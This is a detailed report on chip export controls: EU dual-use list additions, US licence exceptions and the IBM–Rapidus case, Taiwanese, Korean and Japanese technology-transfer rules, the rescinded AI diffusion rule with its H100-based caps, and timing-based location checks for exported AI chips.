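The public record does not show whether Wassenaar members ever discussed this exact wording. The route also took about 29 months, nearly as long as the three years CSIS gives as the upper limit for a new Wassenaar entry. For most of that time, the Dutch rule already covered direct sales from the Netherlands, ASML's home country, so the common list mainly added protection against exports through other EU countries.

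The EU controls only partly replaced the Dutch list. The collection the Commission published in July 2026 still included Dutch controls on lithography, deposition, etching and measuring equipment. The overlay limit in the EU entry probably excludes ASML's older, less accurate 1970i and 1980i machines, for which the Netherlands has required its own licences since 2024.

The common list also helped the Dutch politically, because they had worried about facing Chinese retaliation alone. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025) says that the Commission wanted to spare individual members from facing outside pressure alone. China would find it harder to punish one country for a rule that all 27 members share, but it could still blame the Dutch government for refusing a particular licence.

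### The chip entries of 2025 and 2026

The Commission announced a second round of additions on 14 September 2026. It again combined the regimes' decisions with further commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The EU published the additions as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 on 19 November, and they took effect the next day.

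The 2025 column of the table draws on the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The 2026 column draws on The Brussels Times' account and *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters by the software company AEB.

| | Added in November 2025 | Added in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Advanced lithography machines; masks for EUV lithography and the thin membranes that protect them | Equipment for EUV lithography, and for developing and inspecting EUV masks |
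| Other chipmaking equipment | Machines for dry etching, for depositing thin films and for growing layers of silicon or silicon-germanium | Machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, and machines that clean wafers one at a time |
| Inspection and testing | Certain scanning electron microscopes; equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures | Some further testing equipment |
| Materials | Wafers with added crystal layers; certain silicon and germanium compounds | Some further chipmaking materials |
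| Chips | Certain integrated circuits, and computers that contain advanced ones | More integrated circuits, including some with one or more digital processing units; power switches |
| Software and know-how | Software that extracts a chip's layout; know-how for gate-all-around transistors | None in the published summaries |

Several of the 2025 entries match American concerns. Those for microscopes and layout software, for example, guard against the copying of chip designs. The entry for gate-all-around know-how, 3E505, concerns the same transistors as the American entry for process recipes, 3E905. A European company now needs a licence to send this know-how to China, even if no American technology is involved.

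Governments still seem to be using national lists to prepare common ones. Finland's list, which the Commission published in July 2026, covered high-performance chips such as the graphics processors used for AI. Four months later, the EU expanded its own entries for advanced computing chips.

### Who still grants the licences

The common list determines whether a European exporter needs a licence, and the exporter's own government decides whether to grant it. In Finland, the foreign ministry decides and customs officers enforce the rules, under a law available on Finlex, the country's legal database. Belgium divides the task further, and a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) cites separate decrees for Flanders and Wallonia.

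Two members can therefore reach different decisions about the same Chinese factory. The dual-use regulation makes this less likely by requiring an authority to check whether another member has refused an essentially identical sale. If one has, the authority must consult that member before approving the sale, and must explain its decision to the other members if it goes ahead. This is stricter than Wassenaar's reporting rules, but it is not a no-undercut rule, because the second government can still approve the sale.

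EU controls also have stronger legal force than anything CoCom or Wassenaar produced. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable" in every member state. National parliaments do not have to copy the list into law first, so once a regulation takes effect, the EU avoids the long delays between a Wassenaar decision and a member's own rules. Companies that break the rules face national penalties.

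Trade within the EU mostly needs no licence. ASML can send an immersion machine to a factory in Germany or Ireland, as long as the commercial documents mention that the machine is subject to control if it leaves the EU. Only items on a much shorter list, Annex IV, which includes some nuclear and missile technology, need a licence to cross an internal border.

A general authorisation called EU001 lets exporters send most items on the common list to close partners outside the EU without applying for each sale. It covers Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States. Exporters may not use it if, for example, they know the goods are for weapons of mass destruction.

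South Korea and Taiwan have some of the world's most important chip factories but are not among the EU001 countries, so ASML needs permission from the Dutch government to send a listed machine there. EU001 also does not apply to items that appear only on a national list. Moving a machine from a national list to the common EU list can therefore make it easier to sell to Japan or the United States, while extending the licence requirement for China to every EU country.

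### Proposals for a new regime

Some officials and researchers wanted to work around Wassenaar altogether. In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other members would carry on without Russia.

CSIS thinks that expelling Russia from Wassenaar is unrealistic. The regime has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia could block any attempt to create one. Other members might object too, and the regime could lose several members instead of one. The allies could set up a new regime, but many countries rely on Wassenaar's lists in their own law, and European governments feared that China would see a new group as directed against it. CSIS reports that experts are more enthusiastic about licence exceptions for countries with equivalent controls, like the one BIS created in September 2024. Such exceptions need no new institution, but the United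 States decides which countries qualify.

The VDMA, a European industry association of more than 3,600 engineering companies, wanted Wassenaar members to adopt the controls they had discussed even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry groups preferred a separate EU regime. The 500 series is closer to what the VDMA asked for because it still relies on Wassenaar for its legal basis.

Just Security's essay proposes a smaller body called "CoCom 2.0". The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would first agree on controls for chipmaking equipment, and later extend them to the rest of the supply chain. The body would supplement Wassenaar and give Taiwan a place in a formal regime. Washington could offer trade benefits to governments that cooperated and use the foreign direct product rule against those that did not.

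The essay argues that if all six had the same controls, the United States would no longer need to apply its own law to allied companies. That would help firms such as ASML. In April 2026 China gave itself the power to forbid companies operating there from obeying foreign rules it considers improper, so a Dutch company subject to American law might have to break either that law or China's. But China could just as well retaliate against a Dutch rule.

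A group of six would not face a Russian veto and could concentrate on the machines its members make, but it would still have to agree about China. The essay calls for limits on Chinese production of ordinary chips as well as advanced ones, whereas the Dutch government says its controls single out no country. Germany and the Netherlands cannot change the EU's list by themselves. If the other EU members disagreed with the six, both countries would have to return to national lists, and the gaps between members would reopen.

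SIPRI's Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta argue that the existing regimes have a unique role, since they have kept working while proposals for alternatives have gained little support. This is fairly weak evidence. Governments may keep an institution because it takes little to maintain, and the 500 series and the American licence exceptions had already given them part of what a new regime would offer.

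The technical discussions are a stronger example. Specialists at Wassenaar worked on the chip and quantum controls that later became law, even though members could not adopt them there. Allied specialists could probably do much of this work without Russia, and they might speak more freely, especially about how Russia obtains Western chips. The value of the meetings also depends on who attends, and in 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to them.

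Wassenaar's influence on outsiders would be harder to replace. György Molnár, the head of its secretariat, told a conference on the arms trade that it holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries and makes its lists available to any government (Molnár, 2026, *General Debate Statement*). Non-members Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls. A government that copies Wassenaar's list can tell China that it is following an international standard, which it could not easily say about a list written by six of China's rivals. SIPRI likewise thinks that the regimes owe much of their legitimacy to controls that do not target particular countries. The 500 series does not target particular countries either, but a country that copies only the Wassenaar list will not adopt the chip controls in the 500 series.

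SIPRI suggests that members might review China's application to join, which has been stalled for years. It admits that this would be very difficult at present. If China joined, the consensus rule would give it a veto over any new control on chip technology.

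## Permission to send chip technology to an ally, 2023 to 2026

European exporters can send most items on the common EU list to ten close partners under a single authorisation. The United States gives its partners access item by item. On 6 September 2024 BIS added 18 entries to its control list, including manufacturing know-how for gate-all-around transistors, and required a licence to send any of these items to any country, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. It put the same requirement on patterned masks for EUV lithography, which it added to an existing entry, and on two kinds of dry-etching machine that were already on the list.

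At the same time, BIS waived the licence requirement for countries with equivalent controls on the same item, through the licence exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC). The United States had offered partners similar relief under its Russia controls in 2022, but only for goods made outside the United States. IEC also covers American machines and know-how.

### What an exporter and a buyer have to do

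A company can use IEC without applying to any authority. It enters the code C70 in its customs filing and thereby certifies that it has met the conditions, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C70*. The exception also covers re-exports, so an eligible item can move from one eligible country to another without a new licence.

Apart from IEC, BIS lets exporters of these items use only restricted versions of four license exceptions, for purposes such as temporary exports and replacement parts. They cannot use Strategic Trade Authorization, the exception through which allies receive many other sensitive goods.

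Buyers face more requirements under Strategic Trade Authorization than under IEC. BIS's rules require a company to sign a statement before it receives goods, promising not to pass them to any country, user or use that American rules prohibit, and to give the US government its export records on request. For many military goods, the company must also agree to inspections. The section on IEC does not require such a statement. American re-export rules still bind the buyer under IEC, but BIS relies much more on the partner government to enforce its own law.

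### Equivalence, one item at a time

To qualify for an item, a country must control it using "equivalent technical parameters" that substantially align with the American ones. BIS therefore compares the wording of control lists. The test does not mention how often a government approves sales to China or how well it inspects factories. A partner could presumably list the same etching machine, approve its export more readily than the United States would, and still qualify. CoCom would also have assessed enforcement under its plan for licence-free trade, which its members never completed.

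BIS keeps the results in a table and alone decides which countries to include. The regulation gives partner governments no procedure for applying, or for appealing if BIS leaves them out. These rows come from the 5 September and 1 November 2024 versions of BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*.

| Item | Eligible from 6 September 2024 | Added by 1 November 2024 |
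|---|---|---|
| Dry-etching machines for advanced chips | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Norway |
| Know-how for making those machines | Australia, Canada, France, Italy, UK | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Norway |
| Know-how for gate-all-around transistors | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Norway |
| Scanning electron microscopes for chips | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Norway |
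| Equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures | Germany, Italy, UK | Finland, Norway |
| Masks for EUV lithography | Italy, UK | Finland, Norway |

Eight countries qualified for at least one item at the start, and 11 did by November. Only Italy, the United Kingdom, Finland and Norway qualified for everything. A German factory could receive an American etching machine under the exception, but a German toolmaker needed an individual licence for the know-how to build one. In *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024), the law firm Morgan Lewis stressed how few countries qualified.

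The table did not include the Netherlands, or South Korea and Taiwan, which have the most advanced chip factories outside the United States. BIS's help page has a link to a chart dated 2 December 2024. The link's title includes "NL" and "NZ", which may mean that BIS was adding the Netherlands and New Zealand.

A country missing from a row can still get the item, because BIS presumes that it will approve applications from close partners. BIS's introduction to the rule mentions this presumption only for Group A:1, but the regulation extends it to Group A:5 and to Group A:6, which includes Taiwan. For most allies, the exception therefore saves time and removes some uncertainty. It puts fairly mild pressure on a government to adopt new controls, much less than the threat of extending American law to its companies.

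It is unclear whether the exception persuaded any ally to adopt controls, but more likely it rewarded an agreement that officials had already reached. Denmark and Finland joined the table after 11 days, and Japan qualified for more items on the same day. That was too little time for a government to write controls in response. Several allies had been introducing similar controls since early 2024, and BIS attributed its own rule to "extensive discussions with international partners".

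BIS expected the September rule to produce about 800 extra submissions from exporters. In *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), it estimated that the changes for Denmark, Finland and Japan would remove 50 submissions. BIS made both forecasts to comply with a law on paperwork, and they do not measure how much companies have used the exception.

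BIS can quickly revise the table on its website, but it can also easily introduce errors. In the November version, the row for software that runs etching machines restricts Japan to two items that the row does not cover. This is probably a clerical error, but a company that took it literally would apply for a licence it did not need. The regulation also refers to the table by date. In December 2025 it still cited the version of 17 September 2024, which did not include Norway, so anyone exporting there had to trust the website over the regulation.

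BIS formally treats the arrangement as temporary. It labels the new entries "plurilateral" in its numbering system, and US law requires the government to seek their adoption by the relevant multilateral regime. For chips, that regime is the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can object.

### A general licence for work already under way

When the rule came out, American companies were already developing gate-all-around transistors with foreign partners, some of them in countries that did not qualify for IEC. BIS therefore treated know-how for these transistors as a special case and issued a general licence, a standing permission that companies can use without applying.

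The general licence lets a company send the know-how to chip developers and manufacturers in Groups A:5 and A:6, which include South Korea and Taiwan, if the development or production began by 6 September 2024. A Korean chipmaker that started a project with an American company in August 2024 could continue it without an individual licence, but the American company would have to apply for one if the project started in October. BIS did not explain what counts as the beginning of development, which matters when two companies sign a contract months before their engineers run the first experiment.

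The permission has limits:

- It does not override the Entity List or most of the other American restrictions on users and uses.
- Companies cannot use it for certain items made at the direction of a firm with its headquarters in China or another country in Groups D:1 and D:5.
- The exporter has to send BIS a report each year, naming everyone involved in the collaboration, describing the know-how and identifying the product if known.

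The first reports were due on 5 November 2024. Later reports are due by 1 February each year and cover the previous calendar year. The IEC exception requires no comparable report, so BIS learns more about a Korean project under the general licence than about a Japanese one under the exception. The reporting rule does not provide for sharing this information with the partner's government.

The second part of the general licence covers deemed exports to existing employees and contractors from China and the other countries in Groups D:1 and D:5. They may see the know-how as it existed in September 2024 and later versions of it. If one of them leaves, the company must tell BIS within 30 days and, if it knows, state whether the person is moving to a country in those groups. BIS can use these reports to track where expertise is going.

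The general licence refers to country groups, not named countries, so the countries it covers can change without an amendment. In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into Group A:5. Under the wording of the rules, an application to send gate-all-around know-how to the Emirates now carries a presumption of approval. The general licence would rarely help there, because an Emirati project would qualify only if it had begun by September 2024.

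### IBM's transistor know-how and a factory in Hokkaido

IBM made a prototype 2-nanometre chip in 2021 using gate-all-around transistors. In December 2022 it agreed to help Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, turn the technology into a manufacturing process. Rapidus engineers would work with IBM researchers at the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State, according to the companies' announcement (AAP, *IBM and Rapidus Form Strategic Partnership to Build Advanced Semiconductor Technology*). The first group arrived in April 2023, according to a Nikkei report cited by DigiTimes, and about 100 engineers had gone by March 2024 (Government of Japan, 2024). Rapidus planned to make the chips at a new plant in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido.

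The public record does not show which American permission IBM has relied on, and it may have an individual licence. But published facts are enough to work out how the 2024 rule would apply.

Under the nationality rule for deemed exports, a Japanese engineer in Albany, New York, can read a recipe for making gate-all-around transistors without a licence. Emailing the recipe to Chitose, Japan, or carrying it there on a laptop, is an ordinary export, and the permission it requires depends on the date.

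| When IBM sends the recipe | Permission it could use |
|---|---|
| Before 6 September 2024 | The gate-all-around entry did not exist, though older entries might have applied |
| 6 to 16 September 2024 | The general licence, since the joint work had begun by the cut-off |
| From 17 September 2024 | IEC, because Japan now qualified for this know-how |

For those 11 days, Japan qualified for the etching machine but not the recipe. Without the general licence, IBM would have needed an individual licence to continue work that had been lawful the week before.

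The difference between the two permissions could matter again as the project grows. Rapidus started making prototypes in Chitose in April 2025. IBM provides manufacturing expertise and oversees core production systems there, according to a Hokkaido Shimbun report summarised by TrendForce (2026). If IBM had only the general licence, its lawyers would have to decide whether production in 2025 was part of the development that began in Albany. A more advanced generation of chips would raise the same question, because the general licence expressly includes future versions of the know-how in its provision for foreign employees but not in its provision for exports to factories. IEC has no cut-off date, so it avoids this problem while Japan stays in the table.

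Other parts of the collaboration need separate checks. IBM (2024) announced in June 2024 that Rapidus would also receive its technology for packaging, which combines several small chips into one finished product. The gate-all-around entry covers only know-how for making the transistor structures in a wafer factory, so packaging falls under other entries or none. An EUV mask sent from the United States to Chitose would need an individual licence because Japan was not eligible for masks in the November 2024 table.

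Nationality also matters in Chitose. If Rapidus hired a Chinese engineer in 2026 and showed that person IBM's recipe, this would be a deemed re-export and would need American permission unless another exemption applied. Showing it to a German or Korean engineer would not need that permission. Rapidus could also easily send the recipe to a company in Germany, which is in the same row of the table as Japan, but it would probably need a licence to send it to a company in South Korea.

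Even with permission and three years of joint work, Rapidus has found the process difficult to master. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, wrote in November that the company had made working gate-all-around transistors but was having trouble combining them into memory cells. This could delay mass production past the 2027 target. Export controls treat know-how as released at a particular moment, and a single email legally counts as a release. A factory needs much longer to learn to use that know-how, so the supplier keeps some influence after sending the files.

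### The AUKUS exemption for defence trade

On 1 September 2024, five days before BIS's rule, the State Department, which licenses American arms exports, introduced a separate exemption for members of the AUKUS security pact. It allowed most military goods and know-how to be traded among the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom without a licence. Australia and the United Kingdom created matching permissions under their own laws.

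The State Department first had to certify to Congress that both partners had export control systems comparable to the American one. This required judging whole systems of law and enforcement, whereas IEC compares technical entries. The exemption has three main conditions. The transfer must stay within the three countries. Everyone involved must be either an American firm registered with the State Department or an approved user in Australia or Britain. The item must not be on the State Department's list of excluded technologies, which it still wants to license individually.

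| | IEC | Gate-all-around general licence | AUKUS exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on access | BIS, by country and item | BIS, by country group and start date | The State Department, by country, user and item |
| What the partner must have | An equivalent entry on its control list | Membership of Group A:5 or A:6 | A comparable export control system |
| Approved list of recipients | No | No | Yes |
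| What it covers | Items listed in September 2024 | Know-how for one kind of transistor | Most military goods and know-how |

The AUKUS exemption has little direct effect on the chip industry because it applies to the State Department's rules. Those rules may cover a circuit specially designed for a missile, but commercial chips, etching machines and gate-all-around recipes fall under BIS's rules. BIS eased its own rules for Australia and Britain in April 2024, bringing them close to its treatment of Canada. Five months later, it required licences to export the newly listed items to all three countries.

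Australia's case shows that the AUKUS exemption and IEC are largely unrelated. Australia is one of only two countries in the AUKUS exemption, yet in November 2024 it did not qualify under IEC for EUV masks or metal 3D printers. Italy, which is outside the pact, qualified for both. Italy had probably put these items on its control list and Australia had not, since eligibility for IEC does not depend on how much Washington trusts a government.

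An approved list gives the United States more assurance about who will hold the technology. It also takes work to maintain and suits defence contractors, who are used to government vetting, better than chip factories with hundreds of suppliers.

### Taiwan's limits on its newest processes

The American rules are mainly meant to keep technology from reaching rivals through allies, but Taiwan also restricts what its companies may take to the allies themselves. In November 2024 its economics minister, J.W. Kuo, said TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, would keep its core technology at home even after it began making 2-nanometre chips abroad. Taipei Times (2024) reported that Taiwanese law required chipmakers' foreign factories to be at least one generation behind their domestic ones. People in the industry call this the "N-1" rule, where N is the newest generation.

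The policy has not been entirely steady. In January 2025 Kuo said that TSMC should decide for itself whether to use its 2-nanometre process in the United States, because times had changed and companies should be guided by profit. Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S* interpreted this as the end of the restriction. A few months later the government strengthened the legal basis for N-1. The new law introduced penalties for violations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed that N-1 would apply to TSMC's American production, although officials left the details for later.

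According to Heise's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US*, the law would probably have hardly any practical effect, because TSMC already introduced each new process in Taiwan. Engineers working on a new process have good reasons to stay near the laboratory that developed it. The law would restrict TSMC only if the company or its American customers wanted the Arizona factories to catch up with those in Taiwan.

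Taiwanese officials later considered a stricter "N-2" rule, under which foreign factories would have to be two generations behind. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* points out that the rule's effect depends on what counts as a generation. Officials could treat TSMC's A16, an improved 2-nanometre process that supplies power through the back of the chip, as part of the 2-nanometre generation or as a new one.

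| How officials count A16 | Newest process allowed abroad under N-1 | Newest process allowed abroad under N-2 |
|---|---|---|
| As a version of the 2-nanometre generation | 3 nm | The generation before 3 nm |
| As a new generation | 2 nm | 3 nm |

TSMC's first Arizona factory would comply in every case. The second is due to start with 3-nanometre chips in 2027. It would break the N-2 rule if A16 counted as a version of the 2-nanometre generation, but comply if A16 counted as a new generation. The government could therefore relax or tighten its policy towards the United States by changing how it counts generations, without changing the number in the rule.

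The timing of 2-nanometre production in Arizona is more sensitive. In 2024 TSMC planned to start this production by the end of the decade, by which time A16 should have been in production in Taiwan for several years. That schedule would satisfy N-1 if A16 counts as a generation, but under N-2 Arizona would have to wait until A16 had a successor. The rule allows the United States to get advanced factories, but gives Taiwan some control over when they can adopt newer processes and keeps the newest production on the island in the meantime.

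In this case, know-how moves between two parts of the same company. TSMC has its own reasons to protect the process in Arizona, so leaks may be less of a worry than with an independent partner. Taiwan is more concerned that the United States might depend less on factories in Taiwan.

### Reviews in South Korea and Japan

South Korea reviews transfers of "national core technologies" individually instead of applying a fixed rule about chip generations. The government's list of these technologies includes processes for advanced memory chips and processors. If the government funded the research, the company needs the industry minister's approval before sending the technology abroad. If the company funded it, the company must report the transfer in advance, and the minister can stop it if it would seriously harm national security.

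Sending know-how to a company's own foreign factory also counts as an export, so Samsung has to consider Korean law when it equips its plant in Taylor, Texas, as does SK Hynix for its planned packaging plant in Indiana. Korea's case-by-case review is more flexible than Taiwan's N-1 rule, because officials can approve a new process for Texas and refuse the same one for China. But it is harder for an American customer to predict, because the outcome depends on what the minister considers a threat, while anyone can work out roughly what N-1 allows.

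Japan requires licences to transfer know-how on its control list, and at the end of 2024 it also began requiring reports of some transfers that had not needed a licence. The reporting rule covers manufacturing know-how in fields where Japanese companies have a strong position that the government fears losing. One such field is photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers put on a wafer before printing a pattern.

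A Japanese company that wants to make photoresist in Arizona would have to tell the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) before transferring the process. METI can then discuss with the company how it will protect the know-how, for example by limiting what local staff can see. If officials still think the technology might leak to a military user, they can require the company to apply for a licence. For a factory in the United States, the procedure would probably involve some paperwork and a discussion with METI. It lets METI intervene before a contract is signed, when the company can most easily change the terms.

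American companies are often unaware of these reviews because the foreign supplier has to handle them. A new chip factory in the United States could still depend on a Taiwanese decision about its main process, a Korean decision about its memory and a Japanese report about its materials. None of the three governments has to coordinate with the others.

### Sending improvements back

Once foreign know-how is in the United States, American export rules apply to it too. If TSMC's engineers in Arizona improve the process for making a 2-nanometre chip, which uses gate-all-around transistors, sending the new version to their colleagues in Taiwan is an export from the United States. This is true even though TSMC developed the original process in Taiwan and owns both factories.

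Taiwan was not in the IEC table of November 2024, so TSMC could not have used that exception. It could probably use the general licence instead, because it was developing its 2-nanometre process well before September 2024. It would then have to describe the transfer in its annual report to BIS. For a process it began developing after the cut-off, it would need an individual licence, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of approval. Samsung would be in much the same position if it sent an improved recipe from Texas to South Korea.

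BIS could remove this extra step by adding Taiwan and South Korea to the table, but under its own test they would first have to adopt equivalent controls on the know-how. Until then, a Taiwanese or South Korean company that builds an advanced factory in the United States may need its own government's permission to transfer its manufacturing process there, and American permission to send an improved version back.

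## Security conditions on AI chips sold to partner countries, 2024 to 2026

The United States relied mainly on each partner to enforce its own law on etching machines and transistor manufacturing processes. It has asked more of countries that buy AI chips, the processors (such as Nvidia's H100) that companies install by the thousand to train and run AI models. A customer in China can rent these chips over the internet without anyone moving them, so BIS wants to know who uses them as well as where they are. BIS returned to its earlier approach to supercomputers, which required buyers to guard the machine, log its use and admit American inspectors.

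### Approving a data centre in advance

In October 2024 BIS opened a programme called Data Center Validated End User. It covers data centres in countries that need a licence for AI chips, except those under a US arms embargo. Once BIS has approved an operator, suppliers can ship chips and other listed equipment to its named sites without a licence for each order. The rule in the Federal Register (2024) sets out what an operator has to do. For a data centre in Saudi Arabia, it would go roughly like this:

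1. The operator gives BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids it to. It also describes its suppliers, its network and any dealings with companies on American blacklists.
2. It submits its security plans. These cover physical protection, computer security, staff vetting, who may enter the building or log in, and how it would report an incident. It also has to explain how much computing power each use requires.
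3. The Saudi government gives the United States assurances that the technology will be safe and secure.
4. Officials from the US Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. They consider Saudi Arabia's export controls as well as the operator's own record, and may visit the site first.
5. BIS sends an approval letter with conditions. It may, for example, bar people who work for certain companies, or limit how much computing power the operator can provide to certain countries.
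6. Every six months the operator reports which chips it holds, when they arrived, how it uses them and what its customers do with them. American officials can check the records on site.

BIS can change, suspend or revoke the approval at any time. The operator cannot pass chips to another company, even within Saudi Arabia, without separate permission.

It is unclear whether step 3 is always necessary. BIS wrote in its announcement that the programme "may" include assurances from the host government, but according to the introduction to the rule, the applicant's government will need to give them.

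Unlike the supercomputer plans, the programme requires regular reports on customers. This could be awkward for an operator that rents computers to a government ministry or a competitor of an American firm. BIS expected only about ten applications, so it was presumably thinking of a few large operators.

### A licence for every country

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries, and argued that some risk of theft or diversion existed even in an ally with strong export controls.

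The rule exempted most buyers in 18 places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose them because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and they had an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further shared interests. The second test has little to do with export controls, so a country with strict customs enforcement but few AI companies might have failed it.

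A company with its headquarters in one of these places could buy chips without a licence if it certified, once, that it would not do any of the following without BIS's permission:

- rent out enough computing power to train a very large AI model to a company from outside the group (BIS drew the line at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations)
- pass the chips to users or uses that American rules prohibit
- pass them to any company located or based outside the group

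Countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. For most other countries, BIS capped the total computing power it would license to each from 2025 to 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap, and deny them after that.

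### The cap in H100s

BIS set the cap at 790 million total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little under 16,000.

BIS seems to have started from a number of H100s and converted it into TPP. All nine of the limits that it set for approved operators are exact multiples of 15,825. Dividing by that figure gives the following:

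| Limit in the diffusion rule | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| What one buyer could receive each year without a licence, even in a capped country | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Amount above which BIS wanted to see an allied buyer's certificate | 253 million | 16,000 |
| A country's cap for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same cap if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
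| One nationally approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

A country that bought newer, faster chips would have reached its cap with fewer of them.

A country that put 50,000 H100s in one data centre and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers could perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in about two months. BIS wanted capped countries to be able to develop all but the most advanced models, which it expected to need much larger clusters by 2027.

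The cap was also less strict than it looked, because chips that went to approved operators did not count towards it. One approved company could eventually have installed more than six times the national cap in a single country, and BIS could approve several companies there. The rule was therefore mainly a way to push large buyers into the approval programme, which required them to accept American security conditions.

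BIS offered two types of approval. Operators from almost anywhere could apply for national approval, which came with the limits in the table. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could instead apply for universal approval, which let them build data centres around the world. They had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power within this group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

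The guidelines for both types, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, open with a general test. An operator needs a record of meeting established standards for physical, computer and staff security, or a credible plan to meet them. It also needs a record of obeying American export law and respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so.

### Allies on the wrong side of the list

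The list of 18 included ten members of the European Union and left out the other 17, among them Poland and Portugal. All 27 had been among the 38 countries that BIS exempted from its Russia controls, as had Switzerland, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which the new list also left out. More than half of the countries that had been fully exempt from the Russia controls therefore faced a cap on AI chips.

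The American rule would have limited more than the number of chips Poland could buy. A German data centre that had bought chips under the exemption would have needed BIS's permission to let a Polish company train a very large model on them, or to sell them to that company. EU law lets most controlled goods move between Germany and Poland without a licence, so the American rule would have added a barrier within the EU's single market.

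Polish companies would also have been at a disadvantage in Poland. A large American cloud company with universal approval and the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, more than the country's entire cap. A Polish competitor would have had to apply for national approval or share the cap with everyone else. BIS would have kept the tally, so the Polish government could not have reserved part of the cap for its universities.

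A government could get up to twice the cap by promising to protect the chips in line with American security interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) has a heading for countries that had made this promise, but no countries were listed under it in February 2025.

### The withdrawal of May 2025

Exporters never had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, which set a deadline of 15 May 2025. That month, under the Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a note by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

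*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, marks the rule as defunct. But CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still contained the guidelines for approved operators in late August 2026, so BIS had apparently not removed them. A foreign buyer who read the regulations without knowing the rule was defunct could have prepared for conditions that nobody was enforcing.

Without the worldwide requirement, BIS's earlier rules decide who needs a licence. Since October 2023 these rules have covered three groups of countries that concern Washington, with an exception for close partners. Poland is in none of the three, so the cap never restricted it in practice. Gulf states did need licences, and BIS has since treated at least one of them individually, moving the United Arab Emirates into Group A:5 in July 2026. Such decisions let Washington fit its terms to each partner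 but, unlike a published cap, do not let other governments work out in advance how to get the same treatment.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

An approved operator's reports are only as reliable as the operator, and inspectors cannot check every site. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would address part of this problem by requiring location verification for exported AI chips. The best-developed method uses timing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains how it works.

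A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. The chip does not report its coordinates and does not need to know them. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

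If a chip that is supposed to be in Riyadh answers a server there within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres from the server and must be in Saudi Arabia. If it answers a server in Dubai within 12 milliseconds, it is at most 1,800 kilometres from that server, which rules out China but not Iran. Inspectors would need several servers, some close to the data centre, to tell neighbouring countries apart.

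A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may have moved, the network may be busy, or the cable may take a long route. An operator can also delay a reply on purpose, but this only makes the chip seem further away. To make a distant chip seem close, a smuggler would have to extract its key and put it in another device in Riyadh, or find a much faster connection than the inspectors had allowed for.

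Even a perfectly accurate location check shows only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what. A chip in Riyadh would give the same reading if a Chinese company rented it. Location checks could therefore supplement the approval programme's customer reports but not replace them.

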